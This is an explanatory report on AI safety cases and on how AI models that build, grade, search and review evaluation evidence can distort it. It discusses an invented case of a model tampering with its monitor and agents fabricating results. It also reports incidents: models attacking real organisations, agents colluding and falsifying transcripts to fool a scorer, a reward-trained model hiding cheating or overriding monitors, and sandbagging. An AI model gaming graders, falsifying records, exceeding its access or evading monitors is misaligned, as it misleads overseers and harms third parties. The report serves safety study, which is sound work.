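# Guarding AI safety cases against evidence that AI systems produced or shaped

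## What a safety case is and where AI systems touch its evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies in nuclear power, offshore oil and aviation have written them for decades. Since about 2024, AI developers and governments have taken up the idea for the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models. An AI safety case relies heavily on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and AI models now do much of the work of building, running, marking and reporting on those tests. If a model gets that work wrong, by accident or otherwise, the argument can look as strong as before even though its evidence no longer shows what people think it shows.

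### Origins in safety engineering

Safety cases began in British nuclear regulation. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, a 1957 fire in a plutonium production pile at Windscale led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of how AI researchers have borrowed the safety case, dates its formal version to 1965. Other industries mostly adopted safety cases after their own disasters. Risktec's *Regulatory reform* traces the wider adoption in Britain and Europe to the chemical accidents at Flixborough and Seveso in the 1970s. In 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster killed 167 people, and the inquiry made 106 recommendations. According to *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), the first was that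 the law should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation.

Before safety cases, a company showed that its plant was safe by showing that it had followed the design rules. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, explain that the accidents of the 1960s to 1980s cast doubt on that approach, because a developer could follow every rule without thinking through the safety of the whole system. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. British nuclear sites still work this way. The inspectors' guide from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) cites licence conditions that require a site to have an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to review its cases periodically.

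Safety engineers use the phrase "paper safety" for a safety case that merely rubber-stamps a decision. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. Cases also grow long. The regulator ONR announced in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) that it was rewriting part of its guidance after a government taskforce called for simpler cases with less repetition.

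### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers commonly split a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something, for example that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes "facts that can be trusted". The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, it would explain why failing these particular tests means that the model could not carry out a real attack.

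A careful reader can check the argument in a safety case from the document alone, but not whether the tests took place as described. For this reason, Buhl and colleagues want a safety case to include a detailed account of how the developer produced each piece of evidence. The provenance of a piece of evidence is its documented history (what made it, when, from what, and who or what has changed it since). Buhl and colleagues also describe a three-stage process in which the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a company board or a regulator acts on it.

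Evidence from tests matters more for AI than for most machines. Lee and colleagues point out that engineers design an aircraft to a specification and can point to design checks and formal proofs, whereas developers largely discover what a frontier model can do after they have trained it. Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have exaggerated this difference. They argue that an aerospace system is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that testing is only one step. In AI safety cases, they say, developers tend to argue that they tested the finished model and found nothing bad. If that criticism is fair, an AI safety case has less other evidence to rely on when the tests are flawed.

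Safety cases have nonetheless spread quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety policies. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea from releasing models to training them. The company said structured safety documentation should be in place before any frontier reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

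### System cards and risk reports

Developers mostly publish two other kinds of document. A system card accompanies a model's release and describes the developer's tests and their results. A risk report is broader. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers all the company's models, including those it uses only internally, as well as its security and safeguards. It also gives an overall judgement for each kind of catastrophic risk. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months.

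The risk report comes close to a safety case in form. To show that its model Claude Opus 4.6 has no dangerous goals that it consistently pursues, Anthropic makes three claims: that its training is unlikely to produce such goals, that its assessment found no sign of them, and that the model could hardly have hidden them from such an assessment. Anthropic regards none of these claims as sufficient alone. The third defends the evidence from the assessment, so Anthropic had already recognized that a model might distort the evidence about itself. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had eight numbered claims on this kind of risk and a section on the argument's limitations.

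A safety case and a risk report differ mainly in scope and consequences. A safety case concerns one system in one setting and usually precedes one decision, whereas a risk report covers a whole company on a timetable. The risk report's conclusion is also a matter of degree; in February, the conclusion for sabotage was "very low but not negligible". A British nuclear operator needs an adequate safety case to comply with its licence, while Anthropic writes its risk reports chiefly under its own policy. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed independent verification of safety claims, and safety evidence before release, among ten gaps for the UK to address.

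System cards are less like a full safety case than risk reports are. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a survey of documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, proposes a good test for them: whether an outsider can trace the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, then to the risk that remains. If a step is missing, the outsider has only the company's summary of its own judgement. Risk reports can fall short too. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covers automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, though the risk itself may still be low.

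### One evaluation in seven steps

Suppose a developer has trained a model, Tarn 3, and wants to let it work unattended on the company's own software. One claim in the safety case is that Tarn 3 does not tamper with the program that monitors its work. To test this, the developer plans 200 tasks that would be easier with the monitor switched off, and will run each one five times, for 1,000 runs in total. It decides in advance to accept the claim only if Tarn 3 tampers with the monitor in fewer than 1% of runs. An older model, Tarn 2, helps design the tasks, run them, record what happens, grade the runs, choose what to analyse, write up the results and review the work.

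Tarn 2 designs the tasks from a page of instructions, and a researcher reads a few dozen of them. In 40 tasks that the researcher did not read, Tarn 2 has set up the files so that nobody could switch the monitor off. The 200 runs of those tasks can only pass. Tasks can also be so obviously tests that the model behaves better in them than it would in real use. Neither fault would show in a table of results.

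An AI agent, meaning a model that uses tools and acts over many steps, then runs the tasks. Twenty-five runs crash, 8 of them because Tarn 3 shut down the monitor. The agent repeats all 25 without problems and keeps only the repeats. The agent might also have given Tarn 3 fewer tools in the tests than it will have in real use, or run short of time and filled in results for runs that never finished.

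Each run should leave a transcript, which records the model's inputs, outputs, tool use and, where the developer keeps it, written reasoning. Tarn 2 wrote the recording program, which cuts off every transcript at a fixed length. In 5 runs, the transcript ends before the tampering. An agent with permission to change the stored files could do more damage by editing them.

A grader, which can be a person, program or AI model, then decides whether each run passes or fails. Here the grader is another copy of Tarn 2. It passes 7 runs in which Tarn 3 disabled the monitor and described this as routine tidying. A grader can be lenient towards a certain style of explanation, or wording in a transcript can sway it.

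That leaves 11 recorded failures. An agent choosing which runs to analyse proposes to drop 20 because the test environment malfunctioned, and 7 of the 20 are failures. The environment may well have malfunctioned in all 20, but the agent looked for faults mostly among the failures, so passing runs with the same faults stayed in the analysis.

Tarn 2 reports the result as 4 failures in 1,000 runs, or 0.4%, and does not mention the exclusions. The correct figure for the remaining runs is 4 in 980, which also rounds to 0.4%. At the review, another copy of Tarn 2 compares the percentage in the draft with the one in the results file and finds they agree. It recommends approval without opening a transcript, and a manager reads the recommendation and signs.

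In fact, Tarn 3 tampered with the monitor in 31 of the 1,025 runs that the agent launched, or 3.0%, which is three times the limit. The rate would be higher without the tasks that could not fail. Most of this could result from ordinary carelessness, and someone could give a passable reason for nearly every choice.

### Fabrication, falsification and selective reporting

Science has had this problem for much longer, and the field of research integrity has grown up around it. Its investigators use forensic tests, which look for signs of error or fraud in reported results or raw data. Some work only from published numbers, checking, for instance, whether a reported average is possible for the number of people in the study. Others obtain the raw files and look for copied rows, or for values that vary less than real measurements do. Universities and journals can go further and compare a paper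 with laboratory notebooks, instrument logs and the memories of the people involved. Many investigators are volunteers, and some of the best-known cases began when a reader thought a table looked odd.

Three distortions from that field matter for safety cases. Fabrication is reporting data or results that no test produced. The agent that runs out of time and enters passes for 50 unfinished runs has fabricated them. A copying error is different because a real result exists, and anyone can correct the error by checking the record. The distinction is somewhat less clear for AI models, since a language model can fill a gap with a plausible figure without clearly deciding to lie. It is simplest to call that fabrication too, because no test produced the figure. Anthropic reports a similar lapse in Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes falsified the results of tools that had failed.

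Falsification is altering real records so that they no longer show what happened, as when an agent deletes the transcript lines in which Tarn 3 stops the monitor. Researchers routinely correct and clean data, but honest cleaning keeps the original and a note of the change. The recording program's cutoff was an error rather than falsification, because it cut every transcript at the same length regardless of what the run contained.

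Selective reporting is showing true results while leaving out others that would change the conclusion. A developer can legitimately drop runs if it sets the exclusion rule before seeing any results, applies it to passes and failures alike, and reports how many runs it removed. Losing a batch to a broken disk is also legitimate if the report mentions it. United States policy on research misconduct treats omitting data as a form of falsification, but omission is worth separating from alteration here because an altered record can conflict with another copy, while an unreported result may leave nothing to compare.

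That policy also exempts honest error, which makes sense when deciding whether a scientist deserves punishment. A safety case has to account for honest error too, because a wrong figure leaves the argument unsupported whatever the cause. The manager who reads 0.4% makes the same decision whether a bug, a sloppy grader or a scheming model produced the figure. Anthropic's definition of sabotage risk accordingly includes a model that alters the results of safety research "either inadvertently or due to its pursuit of dangerous goals".

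Intent affects how hard the distortion is to find. A bug usually has the same effect everywhere and can leave the results file inconsistent with the transcripts. A model that meant to mislead could change both, keep each change small, and leave alone the runs that people were likely to inspect. Anthropic describes a model that repeatedly and subtly misreports research until the company trusts a safeguard that the model can later exploit. But accidental distortions can also go undetected for a long time, particularly those that make a model look safe, because people seldom recheck a result they were hoping for.

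### Which model does the checking

If Tarn 3 reviewed the report on Tarn 3, the reasoning would be circular, because the review is worth relying on only if Tarn 3 is trustworthy, which the report is supposed to help settle. Developers do ask for such reviews. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Claude Mythos 5's review of the draft August risk report. The review opened with the model's own conflict of interest. Such reviews can be useful when they find faults, because a person can check a fault, but an approval offers much less to check.

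The reasoning is less circular with Tarn 2 as the grader, because the developer has watched Tarn 2 at work for months and can have people re-mark some of its grades. But trust in each model then depends on trust in the one before it. Tarn 3, once approved, will presumably grade Tarn 4, and a flaw that Tarn 2 missed in Tarn 3 will then affect the evidence about Tarn 4. Models from one family also share much of their training, so they may well overlook the same things. Evidence is under a shared influence when one AI system or model family affects several pieces of it, so that they can all be wrong together. In the invented evaluation, Tarn 2 influenced the tasks, the transcripts, the grades, the write-up and the review. OpenAI's September guidelines address part of this problem. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that, under the guidelines, a developer should be able to identify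 every downstream use of a model that proves to be misaligned, such as generating data or grading, so that it can undo the model's effects.

A model from another company has no obvious stake in Tarn 3's approval and was trained differently, so it is less likely to repeat Tarn 2's mistakes. It is not wholly independent, since developers train on much of the same public text. Tarn's developer would also have to let it read confidential transcripts. It may also grade this kind of task less accurately than Tarn 2, in which case the developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a second opinion.

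## Where AI systems already build, grade and select the evidence

Tarn 2 is invented, but AI companies already use models for nearly all of its jobs. Most public detail concerns Anthropic and its Claude models. Anthropic discloses an unusual amount about this, so the lack of similar reports about its competitors is little evidence that they use models differently.

### Building and repairing the tests

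Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports, in a passage on "evaluation integrity under time pressure", that staff used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems. They did this through Claude Code, a tool that lets a model read, change and run software. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, meaning one whose goals conflict with its developer's intentions, could influence the systems meant to measure it. It also expected the problem to grow, because hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

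Anthropic thought the risk was small in this case. It believed that its standard training was unlikely to produce a model with coherent dangerous goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. But the search for that evidence relied on evaluations, and Opus 4.6 had helped to repair evaluation infrastructure. Anthropic did not say which evaluations the model had worked on, so an outsider can't tell how much of the evidence about its goals depended on its own repairs, if any did. The belief about training doesn't have this problem, though it is a judgement about Anthropic's methods more than a finding about Opus 4.6. Neither reason rules out accidental bugs in the repairs, which a model with good intentions could still introduce.

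An engineer can also change a result a great deal without editing any scores, by changing the agent's scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. On one of Anthropic's automated tests, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. Someone who ran only the standard scaffold, even with no intent to mislead, would have reported less than half of the performance the model could reach.

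Anthropic had set score limits on its automated tests below which it could easily rule out that a model was able to do an entry-level researcher's job. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those limits, so Anthropic based its release decision mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could fully replace such a researcher with current or near-future scaffolding, though some thought it could with a powerful enough scaffold. A model can't easily distort that kind of evidence by editing code, but the opinions of 16 colleagues are limited evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford found the company's justifications flimsy and worried that Claude models were doing so much of the evaluation.

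### Searching the transcripts

In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the real internet during a cybersecurity test. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Anthropic admitted at the time that it and the partner that built the tests could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, Anthropic relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look. On July 30 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

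Anthropic (2026) published a fuller account in September. The search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 system card came out in February, about six months before Anthropic learned of the break-in.

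The miss shows what can go wrong when an agent selects the evidence. An agent searching a large archive usually tries some queries, follows up the results, and stops when it judges that it has finished, without opening every file. Its summary then doesn't distinguish transcripts it never opened from those it read and found clean. The July result gave an accurate count of the incidents found, but it covered less than people thought.

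Anthropic next widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and changed the method. A simple scan checked them all for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million, a little under 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

It is somewhat reassuring that the scan found all four known incidents. A scan that catches only half of all such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and one that catches 70% would do so about 24% of the time. The result therefore makes a very poor scan unlikely, but a mediocre one is still plausible. The calculation also assumes that any undiscovered incidents resemble the discovered ones, and Anthropic already knew what those looked like.

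However, people could not have done Claude's review themselves. Someone who read one flagged transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to get through 9.2 million, and a minute is far too short for some of them, since each run in the four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Realistically, without Claude's review, nobody would have looked at most of these transcripts.

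Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 in a similar way after discovering that its filters against biological weapons had not run on its contractors' chats for 11 months. The setting that switched off the filters had also switched off the logging of suspicious traffic, so only the raw transcripts remained. The Next Web reports that Sonnet 5 screened the human side of about 133 million exchanges and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which testers deliberately sought harmful answers. Staff read the 62, plus 30 random transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

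People therefore read 92 transcripts, and Anthropic relied on Sonnet 5's judgement for nearly everything else. Sonnet 5 had flagged all 92, so they provide some evidence of how often it raised a false alarm but none of how often it overlooked a dangerous conversation. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, though partly for the separate reason that most of the conversations were short.

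The company also monitors its own staff's everyday use of Claude for signs of sabotage. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes how Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 read samples of the traffic and raise alerts, further automated stages filter and summarize the alerts, and researchers read around 50 cases a week. The filtering cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, and without it 50 cases a week would be far too few. In two cases it also removes most of the true alarms. Repeated misbehaviour should still show up eventually if the filter drops true alarms more or less at random, but if it consistently drops one kind, the researchers may never see that kind.

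### Grading by models of the same family

In all of these searches, Claude models judged the conduct of other Claude models or of people using them. The same is true of much formal grading. Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.6 used automated audits to review thousands of transcripts. Opus 4.8 reviews changes to the company's code, and a Mythos model rates training environments by whether they would teach a model to seek power. thezvi approves of this check but points out that it works only if each training task is what it appears to be. If a task is missing a piece, so that a model can succeed only by going around the rules, a grader that reads the description may not detect this.

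The September account of the break-ins contains the best evidence of how a model can fail as a grader. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was inside a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One new set of monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed this one because the monitor concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. In the invented evaluation, Tarn 2 made much the same mistake when it accepted "routine tidying" as an explanation for disabling a monitor. A grader can make this mistake even when the record has not been falsified.

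Those monitors did catch the other incidents. Other monitors did better: those that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, and the cyberattack filters that Anthropic ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents that it studied in depth. So Claude can monitor Claude at least some of the time. What the grader sees seems to matter a lot. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool's output without the preceding context, they were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident. This suggests that a grader should judge at least once without reading the tested model's explanation.

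People can make the same mistake. In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. By September, the company thought that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion, and that the July account had relied too heavily on Claude's description of its own beliefs.

Grading errors also occur in ordinary benchmark scores. Anthropic uses software to detect when a model has reached an answer by an unintended route, for instance by finding it leaked online. After the release of Opus 4.6, an improved version of that software flagged three more such answers on BrowseComp, a test of web research. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The software also flagged 11 answers from runs of the same test in which several agents worked together. Anthropic removed the leaks and ran those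 questions again, and 8 of the 11 answers remained correct, so that score also fell by 0.24 points. Anthropic could make these small corrections because it still had the runs and was willing to grade them again, and it listed them in the system card's public changelog.

Anthropic also tests its models for self-preference, a tendency to favour work by themselves or related models. A good result would make favouritism less of a worry, but it would not show that two Claude models detect different faults.

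### Claude's review of the August risk report

Anthropic had Claude review the alignment assessment in the May system card for Opus 4.8, and in August it had a copy of Mythos 5 review a draft of the company's risk report. Anthropic gave the model access to internal Slack channels, internal documents and the codebase, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or unnecessarily redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. The Next Web reports that it opened with the caveat "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models" and then described the misalignment section as candid and largely faithful.

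Mythos 5 made three criticisms. One part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also redacted an entire incident, when it could have published an abstracted version, and Mythos 5 rated that incident among the most informative about how well Anthropic's models were aligned.

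The leak affects the quality of the evidence. A model that has seen an alignment test during training may pass because it has learned the answers, and its score is then weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The redaction looks more like selective reporting, although Anthropic may have had good reasons for it. An outside reader would have struggled to discover either problem from the published report.

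Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that with more time it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in more detail. It published the report anyway, with the review included, so the review came too late to change much. A reviewer that needs 24 minutes could have read a draft weeks earlier, or read every draft, but people seem to have lacked the time to act on what it found.

Here too, the criticisms are more useful as evidence than the approval. Anthropic's staff can check whether the exclusion mechanism failed. Mythos 5 also disclosed that the decision to raise the official level of risk "was genuinely contested inside the company", which readers would not otherwise have known. But outsiders can't read the Slack messages they would need to check "largely faithful", and a model acting to protect itself could have offered some real but harmless criticisms to make its approval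 more convincing. There is no sign that Mythos 5 did this, but the review would look much the same if it had.

For this report, the AI reviewer could compare the text with far more of Anthropic's records than the outside human reviewers could. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who assessed the same section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it.

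### Whether a model could distort the evidence on purpose

Anthropic's August risk report covers eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, and two of them concern safety research. In diffuse sandbagging, a model does slightly worse work than it could across many safety projects. In targeted undermining, it sabotages particular research. Targeted undermining produces at least one specific error that somebody could find, even if it is a single line in a large codebase, whereas sandbagging might involve no false statements, only weak tests and bugs that the model could have caught but didn't.

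Anthropic's main defence is its first numbered claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The evidence, as thezvi summarizes it, is that the models do badly in tests of four skills: reasoning through something complicated without writing it down, keeping a plan out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving selectively.

Whether an evaluation of ordinary size can catch a model depends largely on how selectively the model misbehaves. Suppose a developer runs 300 tests. A model that tampers with the monitor in 1 run out of 100 will do it at least once in those tests about 95% of the time. A model that can hold itself to 1 run in 10,000 will do it only about 3% of the time, and could still tamper hundreds of times in real use if it runs millions of tasks. Keeping to such a low rate takes some skill, because each copy of the model has to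 decide without knowing what the other copies have done. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes tests of whether the model can deliberately take an action very rarely and whether it can hide a secret password.

One objection is that a model with strong covert capabilities could hide them by doing badly on the tests. The first limitation Anthropic lists for its argument is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and it accepts that many of its other claims would fail if they did. A partial answer is that a model would need those same capabilities to fail the tests convincingly without leaving any trace in its written reasoning, and that earlier, weaker models would probably have been detected while still learning to do this. That answer works only if capabilities grow gradually, and the next limitation Anthropic lists is that they might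 not. Covert skill has already improved in at least one respect, since Anthropic found Opus 4.6 better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors.

thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, though he is sceptical of the evidence for it. He is less willing to accept that Anthropic would notice a misbehaving model in its logs. The company had run cybersecurity tests with an open internet connection, and in some of them models had attacked real organizations, and it found out only through a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. That is a fair objection.

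Anthropic found that Claude never tried to hide what it had done in those cases, so failures that a model did try to hide would presumably be even harder to notice.

Anthropic's official risk estimate has moved in the same direction. In April, its report on Claude Mythos Preview rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for previous models. By August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents and maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low".

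### How well the models do this work

The August analysis of misalignment covers intentional harm but not sloppy code or honest mistakes, as thezvi notes. A safety case has to cover those too, and they are much easier to document than intentional harm.

The system card for Opus 4.8 gives five examples of the model falling short of human researchers. Anthropic labels two as fabrication. In three, the model ignored a correction, and in two of those it also skipped an easy check. The remaining example is a failure to follow instructions. Anthropic chose these examples to show why the model could not replace its researchers, so they don't show how often such failures happen. Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.8 was markedly more honest than its predecessor when working as an agent, and less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported.

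The ignored corrections may be the more awkward finding for anyone who relies on human oversight. A researcher who tells the agent about a wrong figure will tend to assume that it has been fixed. If the agent ignores the correction, the wrong figure can reach the final report while everyone believes it was fixed.

Stronger models still make poor judgements. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and it solved some that had defeated every public model METR had previously evaluated. It still occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. An agent that selects evidence for a safety case has to make the same choices, and a poor choice does not make any individual number wrong. METR concluded that Mythos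 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

Anthropic's CoBench gives a rough measure of how well models debug, which is the job Opus 4.6 did on its own evaluations. CoBench tests whether a model can find the root cause of problems the company has already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and Model 2, a more capable model that Anthropic keeps for internal use, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85%. The test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, so the success rate on everyday bugs must be higher. But a hurried team is most likely to give a model the difficult bugs, where it is also least able to check the model's work.

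A model may also cheat on work that it is able to do properly. In one experiment, Anthropic trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to pursue reward. When a task seemed to involve a reward or a grader, the model became more likely to maximize its result by any means it could find, including means it had not met in training. When it learned that someone would check for cheating, it often tried to hide the attempt or override the monitor. When nothing suggested a grader, it still behaved much like a well-aligned model. Because Anthropic deliberately trained the model to pursue reward, the experiment shows that this behavior can happen, but not that it is usual. Still, an agent that runs evaluations for a safety case nearly always encounters something that looks like a grader, even if it is only a program that checks whether all the results are in.

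Evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make even an accurate transcript misleading, because the model would have acted differently in ordinary use. The reward-seeking version of Opus 4.8 cheated significantly less on an impossible coding task when the task looked like a test for cheating, whereas the same framing had made little difference before the extra training. Counting how often a model mentions being tested is not enough to detect this awareness, because Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Anthropic has therefore repeated some of its audits while suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested. For Opus 4.8, it reported concerning hints of awareness with apparently modest effects on behaviour, while thezvi suspects that awareness undermines alignment assessments quite a bit,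 and more so if the model really is dangerous. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated, and this time they were right, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

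## Altered records and AI analysts in the Hugging Face incident

The events that prompted Anthropic to search its own logs took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to break into a target program through one specified weakness. One was an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into in the intended way, so many agents had impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, after the attack was over, and disclosed the incident two days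 later.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its answer in the wrong way. The outside investigators told Forlini (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026) that nearly all of the agents' effort went into convincing this scorer, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

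OpenAI was not running any check of that kind. An agent could have passed just by submitting the answer, so the scores could have been wrong even if every transcript was accurate. That error would have made the models look better at hacking than they were, which might have made OpenAI more cautious about releasing them. A doctored transcript, by contrast, hides the cheating, which a safety case must account for if it makes claims about a model's conduct.

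### Falsified entries in the transcripts

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' behaviour and published their findings on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). At least 96 transcripts (about 7%) contained entries that an agent had falsified. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print the word REAL, but the recorded output is SPOOFTEST. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests like this one. They found no agent that had gone on to fake a whole successful break-in.

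Interest in tampering was more widespread. At least 20% of the agents clearly expressed it in their written reasoning. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scorer, were around 50%. When agents gave a reason for altering transcripts, it was always to trick the automated scorer, never people. They also seemed uninterested in falsifying their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. The investigators aren't sure why, but one of their guesses is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning, so the models may have learned that scorers ignore it. This lack of interest was lucky for the investigators, because agents openly discussed in their reasoning what they were doing to the rest of the record.

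These entries were false when the system recorded them, so secure logging, which protects records against later changes, would have preserved the false version.

Many agents also aimed to delete or rewrite earlier entries, particularly those showing that they had seen an answer too soon. They often edited log files they could reach, but this did not affect OpenAI's transcripts, which came from a different logging system. For the period up to July 13, Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent changed its transcript afterwards. By July 19, agents had administrator access to the system that held their messages, and OpenAI did not copy those messages for analysis until July 20. The investigators couldn't rule out that agents had materially altered the messages, but thought it unlikely because every attempt they saw had failed and the agents had little reason to try.

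### Subtler changes

The 96 cases that the investigators found were obvious, which is partly why they found them. They acknowledge that sufficiently ambitious tampering, if it worked, might leave no sign in the transcript. Their search also missed some cases that did leave signs, including one by the agent that had started the message exchange, so they expect the true share to be somewhat above 7%. Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, because the computer it was using had reset or the record stopped early.

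The investigators nevertheless thought subtler falsification was unlikely. Altering a record undetectably is much harder than printing a test word, and they would have expected to find some partly successful attempts if agents had been trying to do it. The technique also required preparation that did appear in the transcripts. The investigators saw no message in which an agent announced that it had succeeded, though they did not search thoroughly for one.

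This argument is reasonable for these agents, which shared their discoveries freely and reasoned about them in plain words. It resembles the argument that a model learning to deceive its developer would probably get caught while it was still bad at deception. But it depends on the investigators noticing the partly successful attempts, and their search had already missed some simple ones. Large-scale hidden falsification still seems improbable here, mostly because the agents were so open with one another, and a developer can't count on future agents being as open.

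### How AI agents did the reading

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, tokens being the word fragments that language models process. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) estimates that the whole set was as long as about 10,000 novels. If each of the three investigators had read a novel a day, they would have needed about nine years to finish.

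The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed other agents. OpenAI provided the computing for free, and the investigators used about $400,000 worth. They ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. Sol went through all of every transcript, picked out relevant entries, rated each from 1 to 5 and explained the rating. Other agents then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote up their conclusions. The human investigators read many of the messages and some selected parts of the transcripts, and tried to check the most important claims.

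The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and for three of the twelve searches the investigators say they did not have time to read and use much of it. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, found the agents' work often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. He half-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation", after the slang for poor-quality AI output. He also pointed out that a single agent could take in only a tiny fraction of the data, so each agent, like the investigators, had more material than it could read.

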